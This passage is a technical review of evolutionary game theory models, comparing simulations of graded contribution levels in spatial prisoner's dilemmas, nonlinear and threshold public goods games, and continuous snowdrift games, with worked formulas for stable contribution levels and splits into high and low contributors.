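Noise helps explain why cooperation at κ = 0.1 ends near b = 1.13 instead of 1.42. At b = 1.13, players who give an eighth have an effective noise of 0.72, more than twice the best value. But noise can't be the whole explanation, because players who give a quarter face an effective temptation of 1.03 at an effective noise of 0.36 and should be able to withstand defectors. They may disappear early, while higher contributors are still doing well. If the higher contributors later lose to defectors, players who give a quarter cannot return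 without mutation.

### What "cooperation efficiency" measures

Huang and Han give a different explanation for the benefit of more levels. They argue that intermediate levels slow swings in cooperation efficiency, defined as the average payoff per game divided by the average contribution, and give clusters of cooperators time to stabilise. Efficiency starts relatively high and falls towards 1 as cooperators gather into clusters. If the clusters hold, it stays there. If defectors break into them, it swings upward and then drops to 0 when the last contributor disappears.

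Efficiency is the average payoff that a contributed unit brings to the partner who receives it. A partner at level t gets b − (b − 1)t from each unit, which is b for a defector and 1 for a full cooperator. At b = 1.02, efficiency is 1.02 for a lone full cooperator among defectors, 1.015 for a pair, 1.01 for a square block of four and 1 for a fully cooperative lattice.

A high efficiency therefore means that much of the contribution is going to defectors. As long as anyone contributes, the value lies between 1 and b, so at b = 1.03 it is at most 3 per cent above 1. A value near 1 at that b doesn't show that cooperation is secure. The measure is useful for tracking how clustered the contributors are, but it doesn't explain why some clusters survive and others fail.

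However, Huang and Han are right about the timing. At b = 1.09 and 1.11, cooperators die out with both m = 1 and m = 2, but much later with m = 2. Half cooperators face effective temptations of 1.043 and 1.052 at these values, just above what they can survive, so one would expect a slow decline.

### Evidence from other networks and copying rules

Tanimoto (2017), in *How does resolution of strategy affect network reciprocity in spatial prisoner's dilemma*, also finds in simulations that a finer choice of strategies raises cooperation compared with the all-or-nothing game. However, the gain does not grow steadily with the number of levels if players use their level as the probability of cooperating fully rather than defecting.

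Kokubo, Tanimoto and Hagishima used a different copying rule in *A study on how Continuous and Mixed strategies differently enhance network reciprocity*. Each of their 4,900 players copies whichever neighbour earned the most, and may cooperate at any level between 0 and 1. In the weak dilemma, on a lattice with eight neighbours per player, an all-or-nothing population drops suddenly from a large majority of cooperators to none once temptation passes a threshold. With a continuous range of levels, some cooperation survives past that threshold. The most common level lies between 0 and 1 unless the dilemma is very weak, and it falls gradually as temptation rises, as in Huang and Han's simulations.

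This rule is a good test of the effective temptation because it compares only who earned more, not by how much. Shrinking all payoffs therefore changes nothing, and low contributors do not suffer from extra noise. A low enough contribution level should withstand almost any temptation. For example, if full cooperators fail at 1.04, a player who gives 0.07 should withstand defectors even at b = 2. The lasting cooperation at high temptation fits this prediction.

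Kokubo and colleagues attribute their result to the game itself, arguing that strong temptation pulls the population towards a mixture of cooperation and defection. Players with intermediate contribution levels can settle at that mixture, whereas a population whose players can only cooperate or defect fully drops to full defection.

They also found that intermediate levels help on networks with twelve neighbours per player, on networks with random shortcuts, and on networks where a few players have very many neighbours. The benefit in the weak dilemma is therefore not limited to the square lattice with four neighbours.

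The size of the benefit may still vary with the lattice. Szabó and colleagues also studied the Kagome lattice, where each player has four neighbours arranged in two triangles. All-or-nothing cooperators survive there up to b = 1.5 when noise is close to zero, and the limit falls steadily as noise rises. Lower contribution levels are less needed on this lattice because full cooperators already withstand high temptation. A lower level would still weaken the temptation, but the extra noise would always hurt cooperation, whereas some extra noise helps on the square lattice.

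### The benefit depends on who bears the cost

The calculation also indicates when partial contribution should not help. The weak dilemma spares contributors any cost when they meet a defector, but other two-player games distribute the cost differently. Write d for the strength of the dilemma, which is b − 1 in the weak dilemma:

| Game | Cost of giving s to a partner who gives t | Dilemma that a lower level faces against defectors |
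|---|---|---|
| weak prisoner's dilemma | d × s × t | weaker |
| two-player public goods game | d × s | the same, with more noise |
| stag-hunt boundary game | d × s × (1 − t) | stronger |

In the stag-hunt boundary game, a defector earns no more against a full cooperator than another full cooperator would, but a cooperator loses payoff against a defector. Two half cooperators each bear part of that loss even though they contribute equally. Partial contribution should therefore hurt cooperation.

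The simulations follow this order. Kokubo and colleagues found that a continuous range of levels helps in the weak dilemma but helps little in the stag-hunt boundary game. The abstract of a later paper by the same group, *Combination of continuous and binary strategies enhances network reciprocity* (Kishimoto, Kokubo and Tanimoto, 2013), repeats that continuous levels are more robust than all or nothing in the weak dilemma. It attributes the advantage in the stag-hunt boundary game to players who cooperate with some probability.

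In *Mixed strategy approach destabilizes cooperation in finite populations with clustering coefficient*, Si, He and colleagues (2024) simulated the two-player public goods game with 10,000 players, each with four neighbours, at κ = 0.1. Cooperation disappeared at d = 0.03 when players could give all or nothing and at d = 0.05 when they could choose any level in between. At the same noise in the weak dilemma, Huang and Han's extra levels raised the temptation at which cooperation disappeared from just above 1.02 to about 1.13 (d = 0.13). Intermediate levels thus help much less when giving to a defector reduces a player's payoff as much as giving to a cooperator does. The small gain in the public goods game could come from noise, since κ = 0.1 may be below the best value for full cooperators.

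On lattices with eight neighbours, Si and colleagues found that the differences between all-or-nothing and graded contributions shrank as the population grew to 160,000. Their comparison for four neighbours used only 10,000 players, the same number Huang and Han used, so part of the gain from graded contributions may be an effect of small populations.

*Diversity of game strategies promotes the evolution of cooperation* (2010) reports a larger benefit in a public goods game. Each player has a cooperation degree between 0 and 1, and players with a higher degree invest more in the common pool. In the simulations, cooperation was substantially higher than with the usual choice between contributing everything and nothing. The study also tracked "altruists" and "egotists", defined by comparison with their neighbours, and no player stayed in either role for long. We would expect this if copying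 makes the inside of each cluster uniform, because then only players on the moving borders have neighbours who give more or less than they do.

If investment is proportional to the cooperation degree and returns are linear, a lower contribution level does not weaken the dilemma, so the effective temptation cannot explain this increase. The increase would have to come from noise or from competition among several levels. Flores and colleagues' public goods simulations give reason for caution, because no mixture of contributions supported more cooperators than a single well-chosen level did.

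### A simulation in which the middle levels die out

*Gradual learning supports cooperation in spatial prisoner's dilemma game* (Szolnoki and Chen, 2019) reports the opposite of Huang and Han's result in what looks like the same model. It also uses the weak dilemma on a square lattice with κ = 0.1, and gives players 22 levels, including full cooperation and full defection. When players copied each other's level, the intermediate levels died out. At a temptation of 1.02, about 40 per cent of the remaining players were full cooperators and the rest were full defectors, as in the all-or-nothing game. The paper concludes that extra levels are redundant and that cooperators can't survive above a temptation of 1.038.

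Their illustration at a temptation of 1.02 does not show whether more contribution levels help cooperation survive higher temptation, because full cooperators can survive there without help. Huang and Han's claim is mainly about temptations between 1.03 and 1.13, where full cooperators fail. The two papers also disagree at 1.02, where Huang and Han found partial cooperators in every simulation that allowed them.

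The two models differ in several ways that could matter:

- Huang and Han's players all update at once, while Szolnoki and Chen's update one at a time.
- Szolnoki and Chen used lattices of up to 6,400 × 6,400 players, on which cooperators are less likely to disappear by chance.
- Szolnoki and Chen treat a level as a probability of cooperating, and a player who copies an intermediate level receives a random value from a narrow range around it.

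The results differ even without intermediate levels. At κ = 0.1, all-or-nothing cooperators die out at a temptation just above 1.02 in Huang and Han's simulations but last until 1.038 in Szolnoki and Chen's. Differences in how players update and in lattice size therefore probably explain part of the disagreement, though neither paper tests this. The disagreement also disappears under another copying rule, in which players move only one small step towards a successful neighbour. Szolnoki and Chen find that intermediate levels raise cooperation under this rule.

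### What mutation would change

Huang and Han's simulations leave open whether the surviving level would last if new levels kept appearing.

Large mutations should not be a serious threat. Defectors are already present in these populations, so a mutant defector introduces no new strategy. A mutant full cooperator among half cooperators at b = 1.03 would have the same disadvantage that eliminated full cooperators earlier.

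Small mutations could be more damaging. In a well-mixed population where everyone gives x, a mutant who gives slightly less gains (b − 1)x per unit withheld. At b = 1.03 and x = 0.5 this is 0.015, compared with 0.4 in the five-player public goods game with r = 3. The gain shrinks as contributions fall but never becomes negative, so contributions should drift towards zero more and more slowly. A lattice may not prevent this, because contests between nearly equal levels are very noisy, as in the linear game. Partial cooperators who survive among nine widely spaced levels might therefore still decline if contributions could change by tiny amounts.

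*Randomness and diversity matter in the maintenance of the public resources* (2017) models a well-mixed public goods game with mutation. Average investment rises with the number of contribution levels and with randomness, which can come from frequent mutation, weak selection or a small population. The number of levels matters most at intermediate selection strength. Under strong selection, it has very little effect, while the mutation rate has a large effect.

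The linear payoff formula suggests why. With five players and r = 3, a player who drops to the next level down gains 0.4 if the only choices are all and nothing, but only 0.05 if there are eight steps. When selection is moderate, chance can outweigh this small advantage, so low contributors persist for longer. When selection is strong, even a gain of 0.05 is enough for lower contributions to win, and only mutation keeps contributions above zero. More levels thus raise average investment without any clusters, but only because lower contributions take over more slowly and less reliably.

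### Survival at a low contribution

In Huang and Han's simulations, adding contribution levels raises the average contribution at a given temptation b until further levels make no difference. At b = 1.02, allowing a half contribution raises the average above its all-or-nothing value, and at b = 1.03 it raises the average from zero.

The drawback is that the levels that survive higher temptation are lower, which reduces the average contribution. Szolnoki and Chen's all-or-nothing cooperators make up 40 per cent of the lattice at a temptation of b = 1.02, so the average contribution is 0.4. Half cooperators face the same effective temptation at b = 1.04. If they also made up 40 per cent of the lattice, the average contribution would be 0.2, ignoring the difference in noise.

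Payoffs fall with the average contribution, since the average payoff per game is the average contribution multiplied by a number between 1 and b. Even if every player at b = 1.08 gave half, each would earn 0.52 per game, compared with 1 under full cooperation. At b = 1.42, only players who give an eighth can survive against defectors, and even if everyone gave that much, each would earn only 0.17.

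## The case that diminishing or threshold returns select a middle contribution

In the weak prisoner's dilemma, partial cooperators persist because they give defectors less to exploit. Nonlinear returns give players a more direct reason to contribute partially. If the first units in the pool are worth much more than later ones, a player does best by helping to provide only the first units.

### Giving until the next unit no longer pays

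Suppose that the group's total contribution gives every member

benefit = b × (1 − exp(−β × total))

Here b is again a benefit, the largest a member can receive, and β sets how quickly the benefit levels off as the pool grows. With b = 10 and β = 1, the first unit in the pool gives each member 6.3, the second 2.3 and the third 0.9. If contributing a unit lowers its giver's payoff by 1, a selfish player would contribute the second unit but not the third.

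The level at which contributions settle in a well-mixed population follows from this payoff. If the other n − 1 members give x each, a mutant who gives y earns

b × (1 − exp(−β × [y + (n − 1)x])) − cy

Starting from y = x, giving slightly more changes the mutant's payoff by bβ × exp(−βnx) − c per unit. This is positive when x is small and negative when x is large. It is zero at

x* = ln(bβ/c) / (βn)

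With b = 10, c = 1, β = 1 and n = 5, x* is 0.46, so the five players together contribute 2.3 units. At that total, a contributor's marginal benefit equals the marginal cost.

When everyone gives 0.46, each player earns 8.54. A single defector would earn only 8.42, as would a single full cooperator.

Molina and Earn (2017) prove this in *Evolutionary stability in continuous nonlinear public goods games* for a wide class of benefit curves in well-mixed populations with linear costs. At the stable level, each player contributes an equal share of the total at which the marginal benefit has fallen to the marginal cost. No other level is stable if a player would gain more from that total than it would cost to provide alone. In the example, the total gives each member a benefit of 9 and costs 2.3, so the condition holds.

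Their proof also covers mutants that are not rare, for instance because several arrived together or chance made them common. Mutants whose contributions are close to the stable level lose to residents at that level, whatever the mutants' share of the population.

Gylling and Brännström (2018), in *Effects of Relatedness on the Evolution of Cooperation*, let both benefits and costs be nonlinear. If each additional unit contributed adds less benefit and costs more than the one before, contributions evolve towards a single level, and no mutant can invade a population at that level, however different its contribution.

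### What neighbours add and what rising costs take away

On Luo and colleagues' network, where offspring settle next to their parents, the benefit of an extra unit counts (n + 2)/n times as much as in a well-mixed population. The stable level becomes

x* = ln[(n + 2)bβ / (nc)] / (βn)

For the same numbers this is 0.53 instead of 0.46. In their simulations, contributions moved towards the predicted level and stayed close to it.

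Gylling and Brännström's model gives a way to compare this gain with the effect of relatedness, which they measure as the average share of a group that carries the same inherited contribution as a given player, counting the player. In a group of five strangers this share is 0.2. Setting the two formulas equal shows that Luo and colleagues' network has the same effect on contributions as a share of 0.28. If the share were 1, everyone in a group would give the same amount, and contributions would reach 0.78, the level that earns the group the most.

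The three levels fall together as cooperation becomes more expensive. For n = 5 and β = 1 they are:

| Benefit-to-cost ratio b/c | Well-mixed population | Network with four neighbours | Best for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.46 |

With diminishing returns, players on the network contribute partially for every b/c between about 0.71 and 106, and each time b/c halves within that range, every player gives 0.14 less. With linear returns on the same network, contributions drop from the maximum to nothing when b/c falls below 3.57.

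Players contribute less than would be best for the group, but this lowers their payoffs only slightly. At b/c = 10 they earn 8.54 each in a well-mixed population and 8.76 on the network, compared with 9.02 at the group's best contribution level, 0.78. Full contribution would earn them 8.93, less than at 0.78, because the last units contributed cost more than the benefit they produce. The group's best level is therefore a better benchmark for these populations than full cooperation.

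Each member contributes less in larger groups. In a well-mixed population, the total stays at 2.3 units whatever the group size, so each member of a group of ten gives 0.23. Luo and colleagues also find that the stable level on their network falls as groups grow.

### S-shaped returns and tipping points

Many common goods bring almost nothing until enough people contribute. Archetti (2018), in *How to Analyze Models of Nonlinear Public Goods*, points out that the effect of a biological molecule usually follows an S-shaped curve as its concentration rises. One example is the growth factors that cancer cells release and share with their neighbours. Luo and colleagues model such goods with

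benefit = b / (1 + exp(−β × (total − T)))

T is the threshold, the total at which the benefit reaches half its maximum, and β now sets how steep the curve is there. An extra unit adds the most benefit when the total is close to T, and less on either side. The marginal benefit can therefore equal the marginal cost at two contribution levels. The lower level is a repellor, or tipping point, because the marginal benefit is rising there. Contributions settle at the higher level, where the marginal benefit is falling.

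Each player can give only between 0 and 1, so one or both of these levels may lie out of reach. Which of them remain depends mainly on T. Luo and colleagues' formulas for groups of five with β = 5 and b/c = 10 give:

| Threshold T | Tipping point | Stable middle level | Where contributions end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | none | 0.27 | at 0.27 from any start |
| 2.5 | 0.33 | 0.67 | at 0.67 from above the tipping point, at 0 from below |
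| 4.5 | 0.73 | none | at 1 from above the tipping point, at 0 from below |

At this benefit-to-cost ratio, there is a stable middle level but no tipping point when T is below 0.84, and a tipping point but no stable middle level when T is above 4.16. Luo and colleagues simulated all three ranges of T, and the populations moved as the formulas predict.

The tipping point exists partly because no player can reach the threshold alone. Molina and Earn, who set no upper limit on contributions, find that a population that contributes nothing is stable only if no player would gain by providing the total alone. With T = 2.5 and b/c = 10, a player who could give more than 3 units would gain by doing so, and the population could move away from zero contributions.

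In this model, an S-shaped benefit curve never makes a population split into high and low contributors. When costs are linear, a population evolves toward a contribution level only if the benefit curve bends downward there. Luo and colleagues' condition for a level to resist nearby mutants has the same requirement. A population that approaches a level in small steps therefore stays there.

### Can a defector overturn the middle level?

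Molina and Earn find that in well-mixed groups, a middle level also resists defectors if a player who stops contributing loses more in benefit than they save in contribution cost. With T = 2.5, β = 5 and b/c = 10, a defector among contributors earns 6.4 and the others earn 9.1, so the middle level resists defectors.

When the benefit is small, defectors can invade a group even if its contribution level is stable against small mutations. With b = 0.9 and c = 1, that level is 0.53, and each player earns 0.07. A lone defector in such a group earns 0.11, so defection can spread.

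Deng and Chu (2011), in *Adaptive Evolution of Cooperation through Darwinian Dynamics in Public Goods Games*, simulated defectors invading a well-mixed population. When the benefit curve was S-shaped and the return high enough, a contribution level above one half was stable. Invading defectors failed to spread, and their contributions evolved up to the level of the others. But with a nearly sharp threshold, a small minority of defectors drove the whole population to zero contribution, and Deng and Chu call the middle level fragile in that case.

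Part of this fragility arises because Deng and Chu apply the benefit curve to the average contribution in the population, although real groups differ in composition. Suppose groups of five need 2.5 units to reach a sharp threshold, and everyone gives 0.5 until 5 per cent of players become defectors. A contributor's group then holds 2.4 units on average, so under Deng and Chu's calculation nobody benefits, and defectors do better because they contribute nothing. If groups instead form at random, a contributor has four contributing partners 81 per cent of the time and gets the full benefit, while a defector's group always falls short. Contributors then do much better than defectors unless the benefit is small.

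### Steepness and threshold on a lattice

Chen and colleagues studied the same S-shaped benefit with players who imitate each other. They placed 100 × 100 players on a square lattice and gave each a random contribution level between 0 and 1. Each player's payoff included the payoffs from all five of its groups. They set the noise to κ = 0.5 and report that the results hold up to about κ = 3. In some runs, a player who copied a neighbour could miss the neighbour's level by up to a tenth of the gap between the two players' levels, which let new levels appear. They averaged the results over 100 random starts.

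Average contributions fell as cooperation became more expensive. As long as the cost was moderate, contributions were highest at an intermediate steepness. The marginal calculation shows why. For T = 2.5, a maximum benefit of 1 and a cost of 0.1 per unit, it gives these levels in a well-mixed group of five:

| Steepness β | Most that one unit returns to its giver | Stable level | Best level for the group |
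|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.025 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.91 | 1 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 0.59 | 0.62 |

At β = 0.1 the benefit curve is almost straight, and players face the same conflict as in the linear game. One more unit adds about 0.12 to the group's benefit but only 0.025 to the contributor's share, so nobody contributes. At β = 1 contributing another unit raises the contributor's own payoff over a wide range of totals, and contributions climb close to the maximum. At β = 10 the benefit is nearly complete soon after the total passes 2.5, so players have no reason to contribute much more.

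The simulations followed this order. With the same cost and threshold, high contributors died out first at β = 0.1, and eventually everyone defected. At β = 1, defectors died out first. At β = 10, low contributors quickly disappeared, and eventually only one contribution level remained.

As the cost c rose, the steepness β that produced the highest contributions rose too. A contributed unit returns at most bβ/4 to its giver, so in a well-mixed group nobody gains by giving unless β exceeds 4c/b. The threshold that produced the highest contributions fell, because groups with high contributors were less able to profit from a high threshold. Beyond a certain cost, full defection took over for every combination of steepness and threshold.

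Chen and colleagues repeated the simulations with a second S-shaped curve that becomes exactly linear as β approaches zero. An intermediate threshold was again best. But when the cost was a tenth of the benefit b, contributions only fell as the curve became steeper. At that cost the linear limit is not a dilemma, because each unit contributed returns a fifth of b to its giver and costs a tenth of b. When the cost reached a fifth of b, an intermediate steepness was best again. Their finding that some curvature helps therefore applies where the linear game is a dilemma.

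### Which middle level wins

Chen and colleagues also give a formula for the total S that maximises a group's combined payoff:

S = T − (1/β) × ln[(1 − 2y − √(1 − 4y)) / (2y)], with y = c / (5βb)

For β = 10, T = 2.5 and c/b = 0.1, y is 0.002 and the optimal S is about 3.12, or 0.62 per player. They report that at high steepness the surviving contribution level is typically close to this optimum.

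They also offer a second rule, that the winner is the smallest contribution with which a uniform group passes the threshold, which here would be just above 0.5. The two rules disagree, and at β = 10 this smaller value is too low. A group with exactly 2.5 units gets only half the benefit, and each member gains by giving more until each contributes 0.59. The second rule holds only if the benefit curve is a true step.

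Chen and colleagues tested how a middle contribution spreads by having three levels, 0.1, 0.55 and 1, compete on a lattice, each starting in its own area, with the threshold T = 2.5. At β = 10, players who gave 0.55 replaced both others. Groups in which everyone gives 0.1 stay far below the threshold and get no benefit. Groups in which everyone gives 0.55 contribute 2.75 units in total and get most of the benefit, while full cooperators contribute nearly twice as much for little extra benefit.

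The front between 0.55 and 1 moved more slowly than the front between 0.55 and 0.1. Payoffs on a straight border show how different the two contests are. With a cost of 0.1 and a maximum benefit of 1 per group:

| Contest at a straight border | Payoff of the player giving 0.55 | Payoff of the other player | Chance that the other copies 0.55 when they compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| against players giving 0.1 | 1.01 | 0.07 | 87 per cent |
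| against players giving 1 | 4.65 | 4.50 | 57 per cent |

The player who gives 0.55 beats the full cooperator partly by free-riding on the full cooperator's contribution. Away from the border, a full cooperator surrounded by other full cooperators earns 4.50, while a player who gives 0.55 among others giving the same earns 4.35. The middle level takes over although a population of full cooperators would be slightly better off.

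At β = 1 the result was less clear. Players who gave 0.55 and players who gave 1 both invaded the area held by those who gave 0.1. The border between the two groups kept shifting back and forth, since the larger contribution brings noticeably more benefit but also costs more.

### One level at the end

Members of these populations usually end up contributing the same amount. Chen and colleagues found that the variance of contributions was close to zero after their simulations had settled, across the settings they tried. The middle level had outcompeted full cooperation and defection rather than coexisting with them.

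Different contribution levels can coexist on the lattice for a long time before the population becomes uniform. This is most likely at intermediate steepness, where several fairly high levels earn similar payoffs and the borders between them fluctuate. At high steepness one level is clearly better than the rest, and the population becomes uniform sooner.

Well-mixed populations behave similarly. Molina and Earn note that two contribution levels close to the stable one, one on each side, can each invade the other and so coexist for a while. Such pairs tend to disappear as the population evolves towards the stable level.

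### Full cooperators beside defectors

However, when players can only give everything or nothing, cooperators and defectors usually coexist. Archetti and Scheuring (2011), in *Coexistence of cooperation and defection in public goods games*, studied goods that are produced once a fixed number of members cooperate. They found that cooperators and defectors can persist together without repeated encounters or relatedness, a mixture that does not occur in the linear game.

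The mixture depends on the chance that a player's contribution makes the difference. De Jaegher (2020), in *High thresholds encouraging the evolution of cooperation in threshold public-good games*, calls this the pivot probability. If k of the n members must cooperate and a fraction p of the population does, it is the probability that exactly k − 1 of a player's n − 1 partners cooperate:

pivot probability = [(n − 1)! / ((k − 1)! (n − k)!)] × p^(k − 1) × (1 − p)^(n − k)

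When a public good requires a minimum number of contributors, cooperators earn more than defectors if the chance that their contribution is decisive exceeds c/b, the cost as a share of the benefit. If one volunteer is enough, a population playing in groups of n settles at a fraction of cooperators equal to 1 − (c/b)^(1/(n − 1)). For five players and c/b = 0.1, this is 44 per cent. Above that fraction, a volunteer is needed too rarely, and defectors earn more.

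At higher costs the mixture can fail. For groups of five with c/b = 0.4:

| Full cooperators needed | Tipping point | Stable share of cooperators | Equal contribution that meets the same threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 20 per cent | 0.2 |
| 2 | 18 per cent | 32 per cent | 0.4 |
| 3 | none | 0 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 68 per cent | 82 per cent | 0.8 |
| 5 | 80 per cent | 100 per cent | 1 |

Cooperation survives when the threshold is low or high but not when three cooperators are needed, because a player's contribution then decides whether the group reaches the threshold at most 37.5 per cent of the time. De Jaegher notes that in lattice simulations cooperation is instead highest at intermediate thresholds, where cooperators gain most from having other cooperators nearby. Chen and colleagues' best thresholds fit that pattern.

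The last column shows that with a sharp threshold of three units, a population in which everyone gives 0.6 resists defectors even at this cost. The group needs every member's contribution to reach the threshold, so a defector loses the whole benefit to save 0.6 of the cost of contributing fully. But a population that starts far below 0.6 cannot reach that level in small steps, because a slightly larger contribution still leaves the group short of the threshold.

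Some biologists suspected that these mixtures need a hidden form of group selection. The usual model sorts players into many temporary groups at once, and groups with enough cooperators leave more offspring. *Cooperation in public goods game does not require assortment*, by Károlyi and Scheuring, removes this feature. Players interact with randomly chosen partners, then two players from different groups compare payoffs and one may replace the other. This model gave the same equations, and simulations with 2,000 players gave almost identical shares of cooperators. It matters that the two players come from different groups, because within one group a defector always earns more than a cooperator.

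Places in the habitat can also stand empty. An empty place contributes as little as a defector, so as the population thins out, cooperators make up a larger share of the remaining players, until no defectors are left. If more than one cooperator is needed to produce the public good, thinning the population further makes cooperation collapse suddenly.

### Can partial contributors invade the mixture?

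When returns diminish and players can give any amount, a mixture of full cooperators and defectors is not a stable alternative to everyone giving the same middle amount. Full cooperators and defectors earn the same in the mixture, but because each further unit adds less benefit, a player who gives an amount in between earns more than either. With b = 10, c = 1, β = 1 and n = 5, cooperators make up 58 per cent of the mixture and both types earn 8.42 on average. A mutant who gives 0.46 earns 8.54 and spreads.

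The mixture has a higher average contribution than a population where everyone gives the same amount, 0.58 compared with 0.46, but a lower payoff. Some of its groups contain so many cooperators that the last units contributed add almost no benefit, while others contain too few. This waste disappears when everyone gives the same amount.

With a sharp threshold, the result depends on where the threshold lies. If the threshold is exactly three units and c/b = 0.1, 85 per cent of players in the mixture cooperate, and every player earns 0.89 of the benefit. Each would earn 0.94 if everyone gave 0.6 instead. But a single player who gives 0.6 cannot invade the mixture, because when two partners cooperate the group needs one more full unit. Full cooperators and defectors cannot invade the uniform population either, so whichever arrangement is established first will persist.

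If the threshold is 2.5 units, the all-or-nothing game is unchanged, because a group still needs three cooperators. But a half-contributor can now complete a group with two full cooperators, while contributing half as much as a third full cooperator would. Half-contributors therefore spread in the mixture of full cooperators and defectors, which a model with only those two strategies would not show.

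In large groups, a uniform population and a mixture of cooperators and defectors have nearly the same average contribution. Archetti's approximation for the share of cooperators in a mixture sets the marginal benefit equal to the marginal cost, just as the uniform level does. With fifty players, a β of 0.1 and a b of 100, everyone in the uniform population still contributes 0.46, while in the mixture 47 per cent contribute fully and the rest contribute nothing.

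## The case that a middle contribution splits into high and low contributors

When costs are linear and returns diminish, a well-mixed population that reaches a middle contribution stays there. According to *The evolutionary origin of cooperators and defectors*, a population can also reach a middle level and then split into high and low contributors. Whether it splits depends largely on the cost curve, particularly on whether each further unit costs less than the one before.

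### The continuous snowdrift game

The snowdrift game takes its name from two drivers stuck on either side of a snowdrift, each of whom would rather let the other shovel but would sooner clear the road alone than stay stuck. In the continuous version, the drivers can shovel as much or as little as they like. A player's own work also helps that player, so the benefit depends on the total:

payoff of a player who gives x when the partner gives y = B(x + y) − C(x)

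In this nonlinear public goods game for two players, both the benefit B and the cost C may be curved. If players benefited only from their partner's contribution, a player giving x whose partner gave y would receive B(y) − C(x), and giving more would only raise that player's cost. Doebeli and Hauert call this case the continuous prisoner's dilemma, where contributions always fall to zero in a well-mixed population.

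The simplest curves that produce interesting results are quadratic:

B(x + y) = b₂(x + y)² + b₁(x + y)

C(x) = c₂x² + c₁x

The numbers b₁ and c₁ set how steeply benefit and cost rise at first, and b₂ and c₂ set how the curves bend. If b₂ is negative, each further unit adds less benefit than the one before. If c₂ is negative, each further unit adds less cost. For a driver who has already put on boots and found the shovel, for example, the second ten minutes of work have a lower cost than the first. If c₂ is positive, each further unit adds more cost, as it does for someone who is getting tired.

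### When a population reaches the middle and when it stays

Suppose everyone gives x and a single mutant gives y. The mutant's payoff minus everyone else's is

(y − x) × [b₁ − c₁ + (4b₂ − 2c₂)x + (b₂ − c₂)(y − x)]

For a mutant very close to x, the last term in the brackets is negligible, so the rest decides whether more or less generous mutants spread. It is zero at

x* = (c₁ − b₁) / (4b₂ − 2c₂)

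This level is convergence stable, so that evolution approaches it from both sides, if 4b₂ − 2c₂ is negative, which means 2b₂ < c₂.

Once everyone gives x*, only the last term remains, and the mutant's advantage is (b₂ − c₂)(y − x*)². This is negative for every mutant if b₂ < c₂, so the middle level then resists small deviations and complete defection alike. If b₂ is greater than c₂, every mutant does better than the residents, whether it gives more or less. A population therefore reaches the middle and then splits if

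2b₂ < c₂ < b₂

Doebeli and Hauert illustrate the possible outcomes with five sets of numbers. In three of them x* is 0.6, but the populations end up in different places:

| b₂ | b₁ | c₂ | c₁ | Middle level x* | Where contributions end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.4 | 6 | −1.6 | 4.56 | 0.6 | at 0.6 first, then at 0 and 1 together |
| −1.5 | 7 | −1 | 4.6 | 0.6 | at 0.6 |
| −0.5 | 3.4 | −1.5 | 4 | 0.6 | at 0 from below 0.6, at 1 from above |
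| −1.5 | 7 | −1 | 8 | none | at 0 |
| −1.5 | 7 | −1 | 2 | none | at 1 |

In the first row, the population approaches a contribution of 0.6 because 2b₂ (−2.8) is below c₂, but it can't stay there because b₂ is above c₂. When everyone gives 0.6, each player earns 3.02. A lone defector would earn 0.07 more and a lone full cooperator 0.03 more. In the second row, a lone defector would earn 0.18 less and a lone full cooperator 0.08 less. Doebeli and Hauert simulated all five cases with 10,000 players and small mutations, and the populations behaved as expected from the conditions.

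The third row assumes that mutations are small. A population of defectors stays at zero if mutants can contribute only slightly more. But a full cooperator in that population would earn 0.4 more than the defectors, so a single large mutation could establish a mixture in which 40 per cent of players cooperate fully.

### How one level becomes two

The kind of game between neighbouring contribution levels changes as the population evolves. Doebeli, Hauert and Killingback (2013) describe the sequence in *A comment on "Towards a rigorous framework for studying 2-player continuous games"*, and the first row of the table can serve as a numerical example.

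Far from the middle contribution of 0.6, one level replaces another. If everyone gives 0.5, a mutant who gives 0.52 earns about 0.005 more. Once everyone gives 0.52, a mutant who gives 0.5 earns 0.004 less, so the lower level can't return. Close to 0.6, two levels can coexist. A mutant who gives 0.61 earns more than a population at 0.59, and a mutant who gives 0.59 has the same advantage in a population at 0.61. Each level therefore does better when it is rare, as cooperators and defectors do in the ordinary snowdrift game.

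The two groups then move apart. If b₂ is greater than c₂, a mutant's payoff in this mixed population is an upward-opening parabola when plotted against its own contribution. The two groups earn the same on average when they coexist, so they lie at equal heights on either side of the parabola's lowest point, and players in each group gain by moving their contributions further from the other group's. For a small change, the gain per unit of contribution is (b₂ − c₂) times the distance between the groups. In the example, this is 0.004 when the groups give 0.59 and 0.61, and 0.08 when they give 0.4 and 0.8. The split therefore starts slowly and speeds up until the groups reach 0 and 1.

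Doebeli, Hauert and Killingback's comment replied to a proposal to classify continuous games by the game that full cooperators play against defectors. Their counterexample uses b₂ = 1, b₁ = 2, c₂ = 5 and c₁ = 1. A defector earns 3 against a full cooperator, who loses 3, while two full cooperators earn 2 each. Everyone would end up defecting if these were the only two behaviours, but when players can vary how much they contribute, the first units are worth giving. The population settles at a contribution of one sixth, where each player earns 0.47 instead of the 0 they would earn if everyone defected.

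### Why linear costs prevent a split

The same reasoning extends to a well-mixed population that plays in groups of n. If the other members give x each, a mutant who gives y earns B(y + (n − 1)x) − C(y). The mutant controls one contribution, but when the whole population's level changes, the total changes n times as much. The benefit curve's bend therefore counts n times when a population approaches a level and only once when a mutant tests it. With curvature meaning the rate at which a curve's slope changes, a split requires

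n × (curvature of the benefit) < curvature of the cost < curvature of the benefit

with both curvatures measured at the middle level.

If the cost is linear, its curvature is zero, and this condition requires the benefit's curvature to be both negative and positive. That is impossible for any group size and any benefit curve, which is why well-mixed populations never split in the saturating and S-shaped games with linear costs.

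For a split, the condition also requires the benefit and cost curves to bend downward, the cost curve more sharply. If the cost curve bends too sharply, however, contributions move away from the middle to one end. Larger groups widen the range between these two limits. With b₂ = −1.4, a split requires a c₂ between −2.8 and −1.4 in pairs and between −7 and −1.4 in groups of five.

In the saturating game for five players, with benefit 10 × (1 − exp(−total)), the cost function affects whether the population splits. When each unit cost 1, the population settled at 0.46. If giving x costs 1 − exp(−2x) instead, the first tenth of a unit costs 0.18 and the last tenth costs 0.03. Contributions then evolve to 0.54, where each player earns 8.66. A lone defector would earn 8.83 there and a lone full cooperator 8.71, so the population splits.

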